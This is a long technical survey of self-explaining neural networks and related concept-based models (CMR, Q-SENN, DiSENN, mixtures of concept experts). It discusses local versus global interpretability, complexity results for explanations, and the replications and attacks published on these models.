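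Without the slope penalty, a network can predict correctly with degenerate weights. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that lacks this penalty but otherwise has the form of a SENN on raw features, plus a constant that also varies with the input. Suppose the truth is y = x₁ + 3x₂. The network can give the first feature the weight (x₁ + 3x₂)/x₁ and the second feature the weight 0. At the input (2, 4), the weights are 7 and 0 instead of 1 and 3, yet the prediction of 14 is correct. These weights satisfy P3 around that input with an L of about 3.4. The SENN's penalty would still penalize them, because the slope (1, 3) is 6.7 away from the weights (7, 0).

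Hammer and colleagues also saw this failure in a trained model. At one test point, the true effects of two features were 0.67 and 0.90, but the model's weights for them were −0.005 and 0.009. The varying constant accounted for nearly all of the model's output. The model's error on test data was 0.0115, close to the lowest possible value of 0.0100, so no one could tell from its predictions that the explanation was wrong.

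Even a small L that held everywhere would not produce a global explanation. In the lender's model, the relevance of debt is −0.8 for someone who owes 25 thousand and rises by 0.01 with each further thousand. This change is slow and happens at the same rate for everyone, but the relevance still reaches zero at a debt of 105 thousand and +0.2 at 125 thousand, where debt would count in the applicant's favour. Only an L of zero, which means constant relevances, gives one rule for all inputs.

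### Equal concept values, different answers

Under the global condition, the concept values would determine the prediction, which the local condition does not guarantee. The global condition would limit the difference in relevances between any two inputs, however far apart, to L times the difference in their concept values. Two inputs with equal concept values would therefore have equal relevances and get the same prediction.

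Consider a single input x with one concept:

h(x) = x² and θ(x) = 2 + x³/8

The inputs −2 and 2 share the concept value 4. Their relevances are 2 − 1 = 1 and 2 + 1 = 3, so the predictions are 4 and 12. The difference comes entirely from the relevance network, whose output still depends on whether x is negative.

This model satisfies P3 everywhere. Around 2 or −2, any L slightly above 0.375 is enough for a small neighbourhood. Near x = 0, the concept value barely changes, so the relevance must barely change too. The cubic term meets this requirement because x³/8 is much smaller than x² near zero. A relevance of 2 + x/2 would also equal 1 and 3 at −2 and 2, but it would violate P3 at zero.

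The training penalty does discourage this behaviour. In one dimension it equals the concept value times the rate at which the relevance changes, here x² × 3x²/8, which is 6 at both −2 and 2. But training computes the penalty only at the training inputs. Suppose the relevance follows the same curve between −2 and 2 and stays constant beyond, at 1 on the left and 3 on the right. If every training input lies outside that interval, the relevance changes only where there are no data, so the penalty is zero at every training input. The inputs −3 and 3 then share the concept value 9 but get the predictions 9 and 27.

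The lender's SENN could therefore extract the same income, debt and years in the job from two applicants' bank statements, but approve one and refuse the other, because its relevance network takes the whole scan as input, including the name and address. The explanations would show that the weights differed but not why. This possibility also fits the earlier shuffling test, in which swapping a SENN's concept values around hardly reduced its accuracy on handwritten digits. A concept bottleneck model would give both applicants the same answer because it computes the answer from the concept values alone.

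### Which global explanations a SENN lacks

The kind of global explanation a SENN most clearly lacks is a fixed rule from concepts to answer. In their 2020 survey, Marcinkevičs and Vogt relate SENNs to an older statistical family, varying-coefficient models, which they call "only locally interpretable" because the coefficients differ between data points. These older models are easier to understand as a whole, however, because an analyst chooses which variable may alter each coefficient. If the weight of debt depends only on the applicant's age, one curve shows that weight for every possible applicant. In a SENN, each relevance can depend on every pixel of the scan, so nobody can draw such a curve for it.

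*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that chooses from a finite set of rules, so that people can read the rules and verify the model before anyone uses it. For example, they can prove that it never answers "apple" when the concept "blue" is active. A SENN produces new weights for each input, so there is no such list to check. An auditor could not confirm that extra debt never helps an applicant by inspecting past decisions, however many there were, because the weight on debt could be positive for the next applicant.

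The meaning of each concept is a partly global element of a SENN's explanation. The encoder h is the same function for all inputs, and a concept's prototypes come from a whole dataset, so what they show about the concept should apply to every prediction. But prototypes illustrate only the top of the scale. If images with a strong diagonal stroke have the highest values of a concept, a reader still has to guess what an image with a value of 0.4 looks like.

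The meaning of a concept may also change between inputs, even when the rule for combining concepts is fixed. The small changes that gave an image of a 9 the concept values of a 2 generally left the relevances unchanged. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* also attacked PrototypeDL, a network whose concept values are distances to learned example images and whose weights are constant, so it meets P3 perfectly, with L = 0. After a small alteration to an image of a 2, the closest prototype was a 0, yet the network still classified the image as a 2.

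A SENN is not interpretable globally because its explanations don't show how the encoder or the relevance network computes its output. Most of that computation happens in the relevance network, which determines how much each concept counts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately gave it most of the capacity. For the photographs in CIFAR-10, their encoder has two convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and their relevance network has five.

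### How far the local explanation reaches

A local explanation has to be right at the input and stay right for some distance around it. The penalty mainly enforces the first requirement. Suppose the concepts are the raw features and the prediction scales with the input, so that doubling every feature doubles the prediction. A SENN that uses the slopes as its relevances can then compute the prediction with no penalty at any input. The distance from the origin scales in this way, and so do much more complicated functions, because scaling doesn't restrict how the output varies from one direction to another. Doubling every pixel value of an image changes its brightness and contrast but not its shapes, so a classifier with such relevances could have no penalty and still respond to shapes in an arbitrarily intricate way. Its relevances would be the correct slopes at each image but might be wrong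 for an image that is only slightly different.

In practice, training doesn't reduce the penalty to zero, because better predictions can offset some of it. P3 requires a neighbourhood around each input but doesn't specify its size, so a SENN gives no indication of how far from an input its explanation holds.

*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) gives an example of such a statement. It studies ordinary networks made of ReLU units, which pass on a positive signal unchanged and block a negative one. As long as no unit switches between passing and blocking, the whole network is exactly linear, so its slope is constant. For a unit with signal z, the distance to the switching point is |z| divided by the length of z's slope. The network's slope provably stays the same within a radius equal to the smallest of these distances over all units.

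On handwritten digits, the median radius was 0.0006. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, the smallest possible edit to a stored image, changing one pixel by one grey level, moves the image by 0.0039, so the guarantee did not cover it. Training the network to enlarge these regions raised the median to 0.0092 with the same accuracy of 98 percent, and to 0.0297 with an accuracy of 97 percent. The larger radius covers a change of about seven grey levels in one pixel. All 10,000 test images lay in different linear regions in the original network, and they still occupied 8,523 regions in the network with the largest regions.

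These figures are conservative, since the slope may change only slightly when one unit switches. They also describe ordinary networks, and a SENN trained for stability may do better. But they show that a guaranteed neighbourhood can be far smaller than the word "local" suggests, and that enlarging it eventually reduces accuracy.

A neighbourhood can also be too small to constrain a network. In their paper on functional transparency, Lee and colleagues train a network to agree with a simple model in the neighbourhood of each example. A linear model with d features can generally fit d examples perfectly, whatever the network outputs for them, so the requirement has an effect only when the neighbourhood contains at least d + 1 examples. That means four for the lender's three features and 785 for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. Beyond that, larger neighbourhoods make the explanation more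 general and the network less flexible.

Hammer and colleagues apply a similar idea to models with input-dependent weights. They argue that a network's exact slope can reflect tiny, noisy fluctuations, so a penalty like the SENN's may align the weights with noise. Their own penalty picks several points x̃ on the lines between an input x and nearby training examples, and averages

(f(x̃) − w₀(x) − w(x)ᵀx̃)²

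over these points. Here w(x) holds the weights computed for x, and w₀(x) is the constant computed for x. The penalty is low only if those weights also predict the model's output some way off. In the experiment where the weights had been close to zero, they became 0.66 and 0.91, against true effects of 0.67 and 0.90, while the error rose only from 0.0115 to 0.0118. This approach ties the meaning of "local" to the spacing of the data, but it still gives no guarantee for a particular input.

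### Is the trade worth it?

A NeurIPS reviewer of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola objected that the stability condition makes the model interpretable only in a very small space around the current input, whereas understanding a prediction requires comparing it with the entire data space. The radii later measured in ordinary networks make this concern about size reasonable. Whether someone needs the wider comparison depends on their question. An applicant who wants to know whether paying off $5,000 would change the decision needs weights that hold across a $5,000 change. An auditor needs an explanation that covers the whole range of applicants, which a SENN's relevances cannot provide at any setting of λ that leaves them free to vary.

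Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola present the limitation as a deliberate trade-off. In the companion paper, they add that there is no reason to expect very distant inputs to have the same explanation. This is plausible for many subjects. Debt may be a greater risk for people with insecure jobs, and a model that gave it the same weight for everyone would be easier to read but wrong about people with secure and insecure jobs alike. In the distance example, if inputs are spread evenly around the origin, the best linear model with fixed weights is easy to understand but useless, because its weights are all zero and it predicts the same distance for every input.

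The added flexibility also helps in practice, as the SENN's advantage over logistic regression on COMPAS shows. In *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, which simulated three phones and three base stations, a SENN earned an average reward of 1.805, compared with 1.803 for an ordinary network and 1.428 for the best hand-written method. Rewards fell as λ increased. The time-series model of Marcinkevičs and Vogt replaces the slope penalty with one on changes in the relevances from one moment to the next. If that penalty forces all such changes to zero, the model becomes an ordinary linear one on its training data.

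But a globally simple rule reduces capacity only if the concepts stay the same. If the concepts are x₁² and x₂² instead of x₁ and x₂, fixed weights of 1 and 1 give the squared distance exactly for every input. As another of the NeurIPS reviewers of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola observed, many ordinary deep networks already end in a linear layer, which applies the same weights to every input, so the complexity is in the features beneath it. A designer can therefore use a fixed rule without losing much accuracy if the encoder is powerful enough and supplies enough features. The concepts, rather than the weights, may then be hard to interpret, because there may be too many to read or they may mean nothing to people.

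## Can a global explanation be recovered?

A SENN explains each prediction with a separate set of weights. To seek an explanation that holds for all inputs, an analyst can combine many local explanations, or a designer can build a model with a fixed list of rules that people can read in advance. Averaging a SENN's relevances is a poor way to combine its local explanations because opposite values cancel out. Explanations that consist of sets of features combine more reliably.

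### Combining local explanations

*Local vs. Global Interpretability*, by Bassan, Amir and Katz, studies two kinds of feature set. A local sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine one prediction, whatever values the other features take. A local contrastive reason is a set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction.

Suppose a lender records whether each applicant has a high income, low debt and a long time in their job, and approves those who have a high income and at least one of the other two. For an applicant with a high income, low debt and a new job, {income, debt} is a sufficient reason, because the lender would approve them however long they had been in the job. {debt} is a contrastive reason, because high debt would lead to a refusal. For an applicant with all three, changing only the debt or only the job would not lead to a refusal, but changing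 both would, so {debt, job} is a contrastive reason.

A global sufficient reason is a set of features that is a sufficient reason for every input. It must share at least one feature with every local contrastive reason. Otherwise, changing the features in some contrastive reason could change the prediction while the features in the global set stayed fixed. A set that overlaps with every set in a collection is called a hitting set, and the smallest hitting set for all the local contrastive reasons is the smallest global sufficient reason. Bassan, Amir and Katz give the example of the contrastive reasons {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. No single feature is in all three, so a hitting set needs at least two features, such as {2, 4}.

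However, {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {2, 6} also overlap with all three, whereas the same paper proves that every model has only one minimal global sufficient reason. The example shows what a hitting set is, but no real model could have exactly those contrastive reasons. To see why, take the applicant who is refused when debt and job change together, and change them one at a time. The applicant still qualifies with high debt, but the lender refuses once the job changes too. So for an applicant with a high income, high debt and a long time in the job, changing the job alone changes the answer. Similarly, every contrastive reason contains a feature that can change the answer alone for some input. The minimal global sufficient reason consists of exactly the features that can do this, which is why there is only one. For this lender, it contains all three features.

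Local explanations can add up to a global one, but only if they cover every possible input, and a model with 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion possible inputs.

The result is also less informative than a formula, because it lists the features that can matter but not how they affect the prediction. For a SENN, there may not even be such a list of concepts. Two inputs with the same concept values can get different predictions, so even the complete set of concepts may not determine the prediction. A list of pixels would always exist, but it would probably include nearly all of them, since almost any pixel can change the prediction for some borderline image.

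### Why the global question can be harder for a linear model

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* measures interpretability by how much computation an explanation requires. These are its results for models with yes-or-no features:

| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this set settle one prediction? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Does this set settle every prediction? | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
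| How small can a set that settles one prediction be? | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| How small can a set that settles every prediction be? | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |

"Polynomial" means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features. Nobody knows a polynomial method for the NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, and most researchers believe none exists. Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are probably harder still.

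For decision trees and neural networks, finding the smallest set of features is easier globally than locally, because there is only one minimal global set, whereas a single prediction can have exponentially many minimal sets. An algorithm can find the global set by starting with all the features and trying to remove each in turn, in any order. For a neural network with n features, this takes about n runs of a verification tool, although each run may be slow.

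Linear models show the opposite pattern. Suppose another lender gives 4 points for a high income, 4 for low debt and 1 for a long time in the job, and approves anyone with at least 4 points. Explaining one decision is easy. For an applicant with all three, income alone guarantees 4 points, so {income} is a sufficient reason. In general, we can find a sufficient reason by ranking the features by the points at stake and fixing them, largest first, until the rest cannot change the decision.

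The other features can only add up to 0, 4 or 8 points, and the job matters only when they add up to exactly 3. The job therefore never changes a decision, even though it has the same positive weight for everyone. With many features, checking whether one of them can ever change a decision means searching for a combination of the other weights whose total falls within a narrow range. This is a version of the subset-sum problem, a standard hard problem in computer science.

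Bassan, Amir and Katz take this as evidence of a "lack of global interpretability" in linear models. That conclusion is too broad, because the weights explain everyone's score, even though they do not directly show which features can ever change a yes-or-no decision. It is reasonable to call a linear model globally interpretable as long as the claim is about its score.

The difficulty also depends on the kind of model. If the weights are small whole numbers, as in most scoring systems, a standard method solves the subset-sum problem quickly. If every feature can take any value within a range, as income roughly can, every feature with a nonzero weight matters unless the model gives everybody the same answer. Linear models and neural networks are in the same class in the table for both global questions, although a linear model is far easier to read. A complexity class describes how hard it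 is to answer one question in the worst case, which is only one aspect of interpretability.

### Global explanations that hold on average

A strict global sufficient reason often has to include nearly every feature, because it cannot leave out a feature that matters for even one input. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, therefore study a weaker requirement. They fix some of an input's features, draw the others at random and calculate the probability that the prediction stays the same. The global version requires the average of this probability over all inputs to reach a chosen level.

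Suppose a lender refuses only applicants who have both a large loan and a low income, and the four combinations of loan size and income are equally common. An applicant with a large loan and a high income is approved. A randomly drawn applicant has a 75 percent chance of also being approved, but among applicants with a large loan, the chance is only 50 percent. Fixing an additional feature can therefore make a local explanation worse.

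Bassan and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with the global average. In the example, the average is 62.5 percent with nothing fixed, 75 percent with either feature fixed and 100 percent with both. An algorithm can therefore start with all the features fixed and keep removing the one that matters least. It can stop when removing any one feature would take the average below the required level, because removing several at once would also take it below that level. On a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that predicts in polynomial time, including neural networks. The corresponding local problem is NP-hard for neural networks.

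Under the weaker requirement, a global explanation may not be unique. If the required level is 70 percent, {loan} and {income} are both minimal global explanations of the same lender, and in the worst case the number of such explanations grows exponentially with the number of features. Even with an average of 95 percent, the omitted features, which might include race, could change one answer in twenty. A fixed dataset can also make an explanation look better than it is. If every applicant in it has a different income, fixing the income leaves only one matching record, so income alone appears to determine every decision.

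*On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) uses the term "global sufficient reason" for something more informative, a condition that guarantees a particular answer. For the lender with three yes-or-no facts, "high income and low debt" guarantees approval. The paper leaves open how hard it is to find such conditions in general. A model built from such conditions avoids the search because they are already written down.

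### Choosing from a list of rules

Debot and colleagues' Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) learns a list of logic rules together with concepts that people have labelled. Each rule specifies whether each concept must be present, must be absent or is irrelevant. For a new input, one neural network predicts the concepts and another, the selector, chooses a rule. The model then applies that rule to the predicted concepts using ordinary logic.

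Suppose a lender's CMR has two rules for approval:

- Rule 1: the applicant has a high income.
- Rule 2: the applicant has a high income and does not have high debt.

Whichever rule the selector chooses, the model refuses everyone without a high income and approves everyone with a high income and no high debt. An auditor can prove both facts before the lender uses the model. But for an applicant with a high income and high debt, rule 1 leads to approval and rule 2 to refusal. The decision then depends on the selector, and the rules do not show how it chooses.

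Debot and colleagues used this kind of proof to verify that a model trained on photographs of celebrities never predicts wavy hair when the concept "bald" is present. This guarantee does not cover the encoder, which might fail to detect that a person is bald.

CMR was usually about as accurate as the other models tested, and much more accurate than standard concept bottlenecks when important concepts were missing. On a task that required adding two handwritten digits, CMR was right 97.3 percent of the time with all the concepts, and a concept bottleneck with a small neural network as its task predictor was right 97.4 percent. After the researchers removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1, CMR's accuracy fell to 94.7 percent and the bottleneck's to 72.5 percent. On the celebrity photographs, CMR reached 63.2 percent, the bottleneck 50.3 percent and an ordinary network 65.3 percent. A concept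 embedding model, which passes extra information along with each concept, did about as well as CMR, with 92.9 percent on the digit task with concepts removed and 65.4 percent on the photographs.

CMR is resilient because its selector works from the whole input rather than from the concepts. Debot and colleagues prove that a CMR can produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers with only three rules, whatever its concepts are. One rule always gives yes, one requires every concept to be present, and one requires every concept to be absent. The selector chooses the first rule to answer yes, and one of the other two that is false for that input to answer no. The list of rules is then short and easy to read, but the selector determines every answer.

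To discourage such rules, training rewards rules that resemble the concept patterns of the positive examples they apply to. An auditor who reads the list can also recognise a rule that always returns yes, and so can tell that a list containing one offers no useful guarantee.

### Choosing from a list of formulas

*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) extends this design from logic rules to other formulas, called experts. One version learns a few linear formulas. Another searches for formulas that use only operations chosen by the user, such as addition and multiplication. In a test on images of a pendulum, the second version recovered the correct formula, 8 × sin(angle) + 10, almost exactly.

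They compared several models on photographs of 200 bird species and 50 kinds of animal, using either all the available concepts or a reduced set. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Birds, all concepts | Birds, reduced set | Animals, all concepts | Animals, reduced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.7 | 81.3 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| New linear formula for each input (LICEM) | 70.4 | 73.0 | 97.6 | 97.5 |
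| CMR with two rules | 0.5 | 61.0 | 96.4 | 96.5 |
| One linear formula | 68.6 | 54.6 | 97.6 | 74.2 |
| Two linear formulas | 70.0 | 68.4 | 97.6 | 97.3 |

CMR failed on the full set of bird concepts. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to its strict logic, since one wrongly predicted concept can make a long rule fail. Such errors affect linear formulas less. With all the concepts, two linear formulas were about as accurate as LICEM, so limiting the number of formulas barely reduced accuracy.

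The last column shows how much a selector can contribute. The reduced set for animals has only nine concepts, such as "stripes" and "flippers". One linear formula reached 74.2 percent accuracy with them, and a small neural network in its place reached only 74.5 percent, so the nine concepts apparently do not contain enough information to do much better. Adding a second linear formula raised accuracy to 97.3 percent, so most of the improvement must have come from information in the image that reached the answer through the selector.

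De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the selector is a black box. This limits what an auditor can conclude even when every formula looks reasonable. Suppose a lender uses two formulas and approves scores of zero or more, with debt in thousands of dollars:

- Formula A: score = 30 − 0.8 × debt
- Formula B: score = 40 − 0.8 × debt

Debt lowers the score in both formulas. But if the selector uses formula A for an applicant who owes 40 thousand and formula B for one who owes 41 thousand, the scores are −2 and +7.2, so the additional debt turns a refusal into an approval. The auditor can still prove that the lender refuses anyone who owes more than 50 thousand, because both formulas give a negative score above that amount.

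### Is a finite list better than a new formula each time?

In an appendix, De Santis and colleagues argue against models that write a new formula for every input. They discuss LICEM, which computes new linear weights for its concepts each time, and DCR, which writes a new logic rule. A SENN does the same with the concepts it discovers. Their case rests on four problems:

- Many formulas can give the right answer for one input, including some that are mathematically valid but meaningless.
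- Nobody can inspect the formulas before an input arrives.
- Experts cannot add a formula that they already know to be correct.
- Information from the input can bypass the concepts, which makes the model harder to correct when inputs are unusual.

The researchers tested the last point by mixing inputs with random noise in equal parts. LICEM's average error reached about 100, and it recovered poorly even when they replaced every predicted concept with its correct value. Models with a finite list of suitable formulas recovered well.

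The points about inspection and expert knowledge apply to any SENN. The other two problems are not limited to models that write new formulas. CMR's three trivial rules show that a finite list of rules can also be meaningless, and the animal results show that information can bypass the concepts through a selector. A finite list only makes these problems easier to notice.

A finite list may also need to be very long. De Santis and colleagues give an upper bound on the error when M linear formulas approximate a smooth function of n concepts:

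error ≤ C × (b − a)² × ‖f⁽²⁾‖ / M^(2/n)

Here each concept ranges from a to b, C is a constant, and ‖f⁽²⁾‖ measures how strongly the function curves. If the function is linear, the last term is zero and one formula is enough. Otherwise, the bound assumes that the formulas divide the space of concept values into equal blocks. The error within a block shrinks with the square of its width, so halving the bound means making each block narrower by a factor of √2 in all n directions, which takes 2^(n/2) times as many formulas. That is twice as many for 2 concepts, 32 times as many for 10, and about 72 quadrillion times as many for the 112 concepts in the bird dataset.

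This is an upper bound, and the experiments needed only a few formulas. But a flexible selector can also keep the list short while leaving the answers unexplained. Suppose the correct answers lie between 0 and 100. The selector could sort inputs into ten groups by their answers, and the "formulas" could be the constants 5, 15, 25, ..., 95. The error would never exceed 5, and twenty constants would halve it, regardless of the number of concepts. This list would be easy to read but wouldn't show how the concepts lead to the answer, so the number of formulas is a poor measure of interpretability unless the selector is also simple.

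### One fixed rule for discovered concepts

Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) describe Q-SENN, which has no selector, as a SENN with constant relevances. Each class has a positive, negative or neutral relation to each concept, which amounts to a weight of +1, −1 or 0 multiplied by one common number. The model discovers 50 concepts without labels and uses an average of 5 for each class. This is enough to distinguish many classes, since 50 concepts can form more than two million groups of five.

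Training starts with an ordinary network. The method selects 50 of its internal features, calculates how strongly each one should count towards each class, and keeps only the strongest connections. It replaces their weights with plus or minus signs and retrains the network with the signs fixed, so that the features adapt to them. It repeats the last steps several times. The equal weights also discourage features that simply detect one class. If a feature counts equally towards two species, a higher value cannot favour one over the other.

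With the same type of base network, the models classified these percentages of images correctly:

| Model | Birds | Birds with misleading backgrounds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.7 | 39.4 | 76.1 |
| Same network with about 5 features per class, not retrained | 77.7 | 36.0 | 58.0 |
| Concept bottleneck with labelled concepts | 82.2 | 36.9 | – |
| Q-SENN | 85.9 | 67.3 | 74.3 |

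ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has no concept labels, so the concept bottleneck could not use it. Q-SENN's accuracy was less than two percentage points below the ordinary network's on both standard datasets. Removing most of the connections without retraining the features to fit the rule reduced accuracy much more, so the retraining was essential. In the test with misleading backgrounds, each bird species appeared with a typical background during training but not during testing. Q-SENN did far better there, which suggests that its features depended less on the background. The comparison did not include the original SENN.

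These results support the idea that a fixed rule reduces accuracy only slightly when the encoder can adapt to it. The list of linear formulas was more than ten points less accurate than an ordinary network on birds, even with all the labelled concepts. The experiments used different base networks, so the figures are not directly comparable, but one likely reason Q-SENN lost less accuracy is that it could choose its own concepts.

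Norrenbrock and colleagues call Q-SENN both locally and globally interpretable. This is justified for the rule that leads from concepts to an answer, because anyone can list the five or so concepts for a species and check whether each counts for or against it, and the same list applies to every image. For ImageNet, the complete rule has about 5,000 plus and minus signs, so people would probably read it one class at a time. As with any fixed rule, though, a plus sign is useful only if the concept has a clear and constant meaning.

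### What about the whole network?

All these models still compute their concepts with a neural network that their rules do not explain. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) extends the list of rules to cover some of the concepts. For example, the model might derive "danger in front" from "pedestrian present". This makes more of the reasoning visible, but neural networks still predict the most basic concepts from the input and select the rules.

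Explaining everything a network does is a much larger task, and it was long the main aim of the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted its focus towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing how models process information at different levels of abstraction.

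## Do the concepts that a self-explaining network learns make sense to people?

A rule that leads from concepts to an answer explains little if people cannot tell what the concepts mean. SENN's training does not reward concepts for being understandable to people, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves judged the concepts by looking at the prototypes. Other researchers have since rebuilt the network, attacked it and changed how it learns its concepts.

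### Rebuilding the network

Omar Elbaghdadi and three fellow graduate students re-implemented SENN from scratch, partly because the public code seemed to contain a major bug. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, they report that their version matched the original's accuracy on MNIST and COMPAS, although the stability penalty reduced accuracy more than in the original experiments. But they had difficulty finding explanations that made sense, and those they found were not typical. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had described their concept 3 as diagonal strokes, but the students saw a horizontal dash together with a diagonal stroke, and added that such explanations "require some imagination".

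They criticised two parts of the design. One is using the images with the highest values as prototypes, which they consider an arbitrary way to interpret a concept. Suppose the images with the highest values all contain a diagonal stroke, and those with the lowest values are all round zeros. Someone who sees only the first group will name the concept "diagonal stroke", while someone who sees only the second will think the same concept measures roundness.

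Their other criticism is that sparsity does not stop concepts from overlapping. An experiment on text supports this. *EDUCE* (Bouchacourt and Denoyer, 2019) describes a model that looks for ten unlabelled concepts in a text. For each concept, it selects an excerpt of three to ten words and decides from the excerpt whether the concept is present. It then predicts the topic from the ten yes-or-no values alone. To test whether the concepts were distinct, Bouchacourt and Denoyer trained a new classifier to identify which concept an excerpt was selected for. On encyclopedia entries, this classifier was right 26 percent of the time for a model without any constraint on its concepts, 44 percent for a model with a sparsity penalty, and 82 percent for EDUCE, which learns its concepts together with a classifier that has to tell them apart. EDUCE also predicted the topic slightly more accurately than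 the sparse model, at 97.0 percent against 96.5.

Distinct excerpts could still lack a clear meaning. Bouchacourt and Denoyer also compared EDUCE's concepts with human annotations of beer reviews. For one concept, 97 percent of the selected text came from passages that people had marked as describing the beer's appearance. For another, 92 percent came from passages about smell. Other concepts were less clear, including one split between smell and taste.

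### Separating the concepts

To reduce overlap, Elbaghdadi and colleagues built DiSENN, a "disentangled" SENN. It replaces the autoencoder with a β-VAE, a type of variational autoencoder. Instead of a single value for each concept, the encoder produces a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random value drawn from that distribution. For each concept, training adds the penalty

β × ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

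The penalty is zero if μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, but then the concept carries no information. Recording anything about an image therefore increases the penalty, and β sets how heavily the penalty is weighted. If two concepts both record stroke thickness, the penalty counts much of the same information twice, so a high β encourages the network to learn concepts that vary independently.

DiSENN also displays each concept differently, by changing its value in small steps, decoding each version and showing the resulting row of images. In one row the digit becomes wider, and in another its angle changes. This answers the criticism of prototypes, because a reader sees a range of values instead of only the highest ones. But some rows are hard to name. In the explanation of a 7, one concept ran from a circular blob through a 7 to a diagonal stroke. Two concepts in the same explanation still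 overlapped, and the students concluded that better explanations would depend on progress in disentanglement research.

Another student project, VaeSENN, tried to keep irrelevant details out of the concepts. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* describes a first autoencoder that learns the "style" of an image, such as the slant of the handwriting. Its decoder also receives the correct digit, so the style values don't need to record it. A second autoencoder then learns the concepts, and its decoder receives the style values, so the concepts only need to record what the style leaves out.

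VaeSENN was about as accurate as SENN on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the students added random noise to the concept values of ten images, VaeSENN's decoded images looked more like digits than SENN's did. They found no clear improvement in how distinct the concepts were. The post treats the smoother concept values as a gain in interpretability, but the students didn't ask anyone to interpret the concepts. Once the style is known, the main thing left to record is which digit the image shows, so the design may also favour concepts that merely identify the class. A concept such as "this is a 7" is easy to understand, but it doesn't explain why the network answered 7.

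Both projects were small, used simple data and relied on the students' own judgement of the explanations. Elbaghdadi and colleagues thought it too harsh to call the original results invalid. Their replication is good evidence that SENN does not reliably produce explanations as clear as the published examples, but it cannot show how often the explanations fail or whether better tuning would improve them.

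### Changing the concepts but not the answer

If a concept stands for a diagonal stroke, its value should change only when the stroke does. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash tested this in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* with a SENN that had learned 12 concepts from handwritten digits. They took an image x, such as a 9, and a target image xₜ of another digit, such as a 2. They then searched for an altered image x\* that minimised

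‖h(x\*) − h(xₜ)‖ + λL_y(f(x\*), y)

The first term brings the concept values close to those of the 2. The second keeps the prediction at the correct answer, y = 9, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. No pixel could change by more than 0.3, or 30 percent of the full range if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The search often succeeded. Across the test set, an altered image's concept values were typically closer to those of an image of a different digit than an unaltered image's were to those of its nearest neighbour of the same digit. The relevances θ(x) generally stayed the same, although the researchers had expected them to change as if the image were a 2. The relevance network takes the image as input, not the concept values, so altering the image can change the concepts without changing the relevances.

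SENN's stability penalty does not prevent this, because it depends only on changes in the relevances. Suppose two concepts each have a constant relevance of 1, and a small change to the input moves their values from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3. The score stays at 4 and the penalty is zero, but the explanation now gives most of the credit to the second concept. The usual stability test also misses the problem, because it divides the change in relevances by the change in concept values. When the relevances are constant, the test gives zero, its best possible result, however much the concept values change.

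PrototypeDL compares images with learned examples, and its distances show how an explanation can fail. One image of a 2 was originally at a distance of 0.23 from the nearest example of a 2. After the image was altered, the nearest example was a 0. This explanation was not only wrong but uninformative, because the distances to all 15 examples were now between 0.94 and 1.63, so the image did not really resemble the 0 either.

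These images are constructed worst cases, so they do not show how much the concepts vary under ordinary conditions. Zheng and colleagues suggest training the encoder on such altered images or limiting how quickly h(x) can change with x. Either could make the concepts more stable, but neither would give them a meaning, since a stable feature may be no more than the average brightness of an image.

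### Guiding concepts without labelling them

Several later models still learn concepts without concept labels but give the encoder more guidance. In *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2022) attach a concept encoder to an ordinary image classifier and drop the relevance network. They train the model so that a decoder can rebuild the image from the concepts, and so that a second classifier, given only the concepts, agrees with the main one. In an optional task, the model also predicts from the concepts whether the image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

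This model classified 91.7 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 84.5 percent for SENN. On ImageNet, the figures were 65.1 and 58.6 percent. However, the main classifier produces these answers without using the concepts. The classifier that uses only the concepts reached 90.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and 59.7 percent on ImageNet, so most of the advantage on ImageNet came from bypassing the concepts. The two classifiers disagreed on about one in ten ImageNet images. In those cases, the explanation supports an answer the model did not give, which cannot happen in a SENN.

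When the decoder was removed, each concept's top images had nothing visible in common, so rebuilding the image helped. But on CIFAR-10 each concept corresponded to a single class, which again makes the explanation circular. On ImageNet some concepts were more general, including one for the faces of cheetahs, tigers and other cats.

Sarkar and colleagues also measured the distance between learned concepts and the concepts that people had labelled in animal photographs. The distance was 0.97 for their model trained without the labels, 0.99 for SENN and 0.91 for a concept bottleneck trained on the labels. The improvement over SENN is small, and the measure is hard to interpret because discovered concepts have no natural order, so someone must first decide which concept to compare with which label. Their main paper contains no user study.

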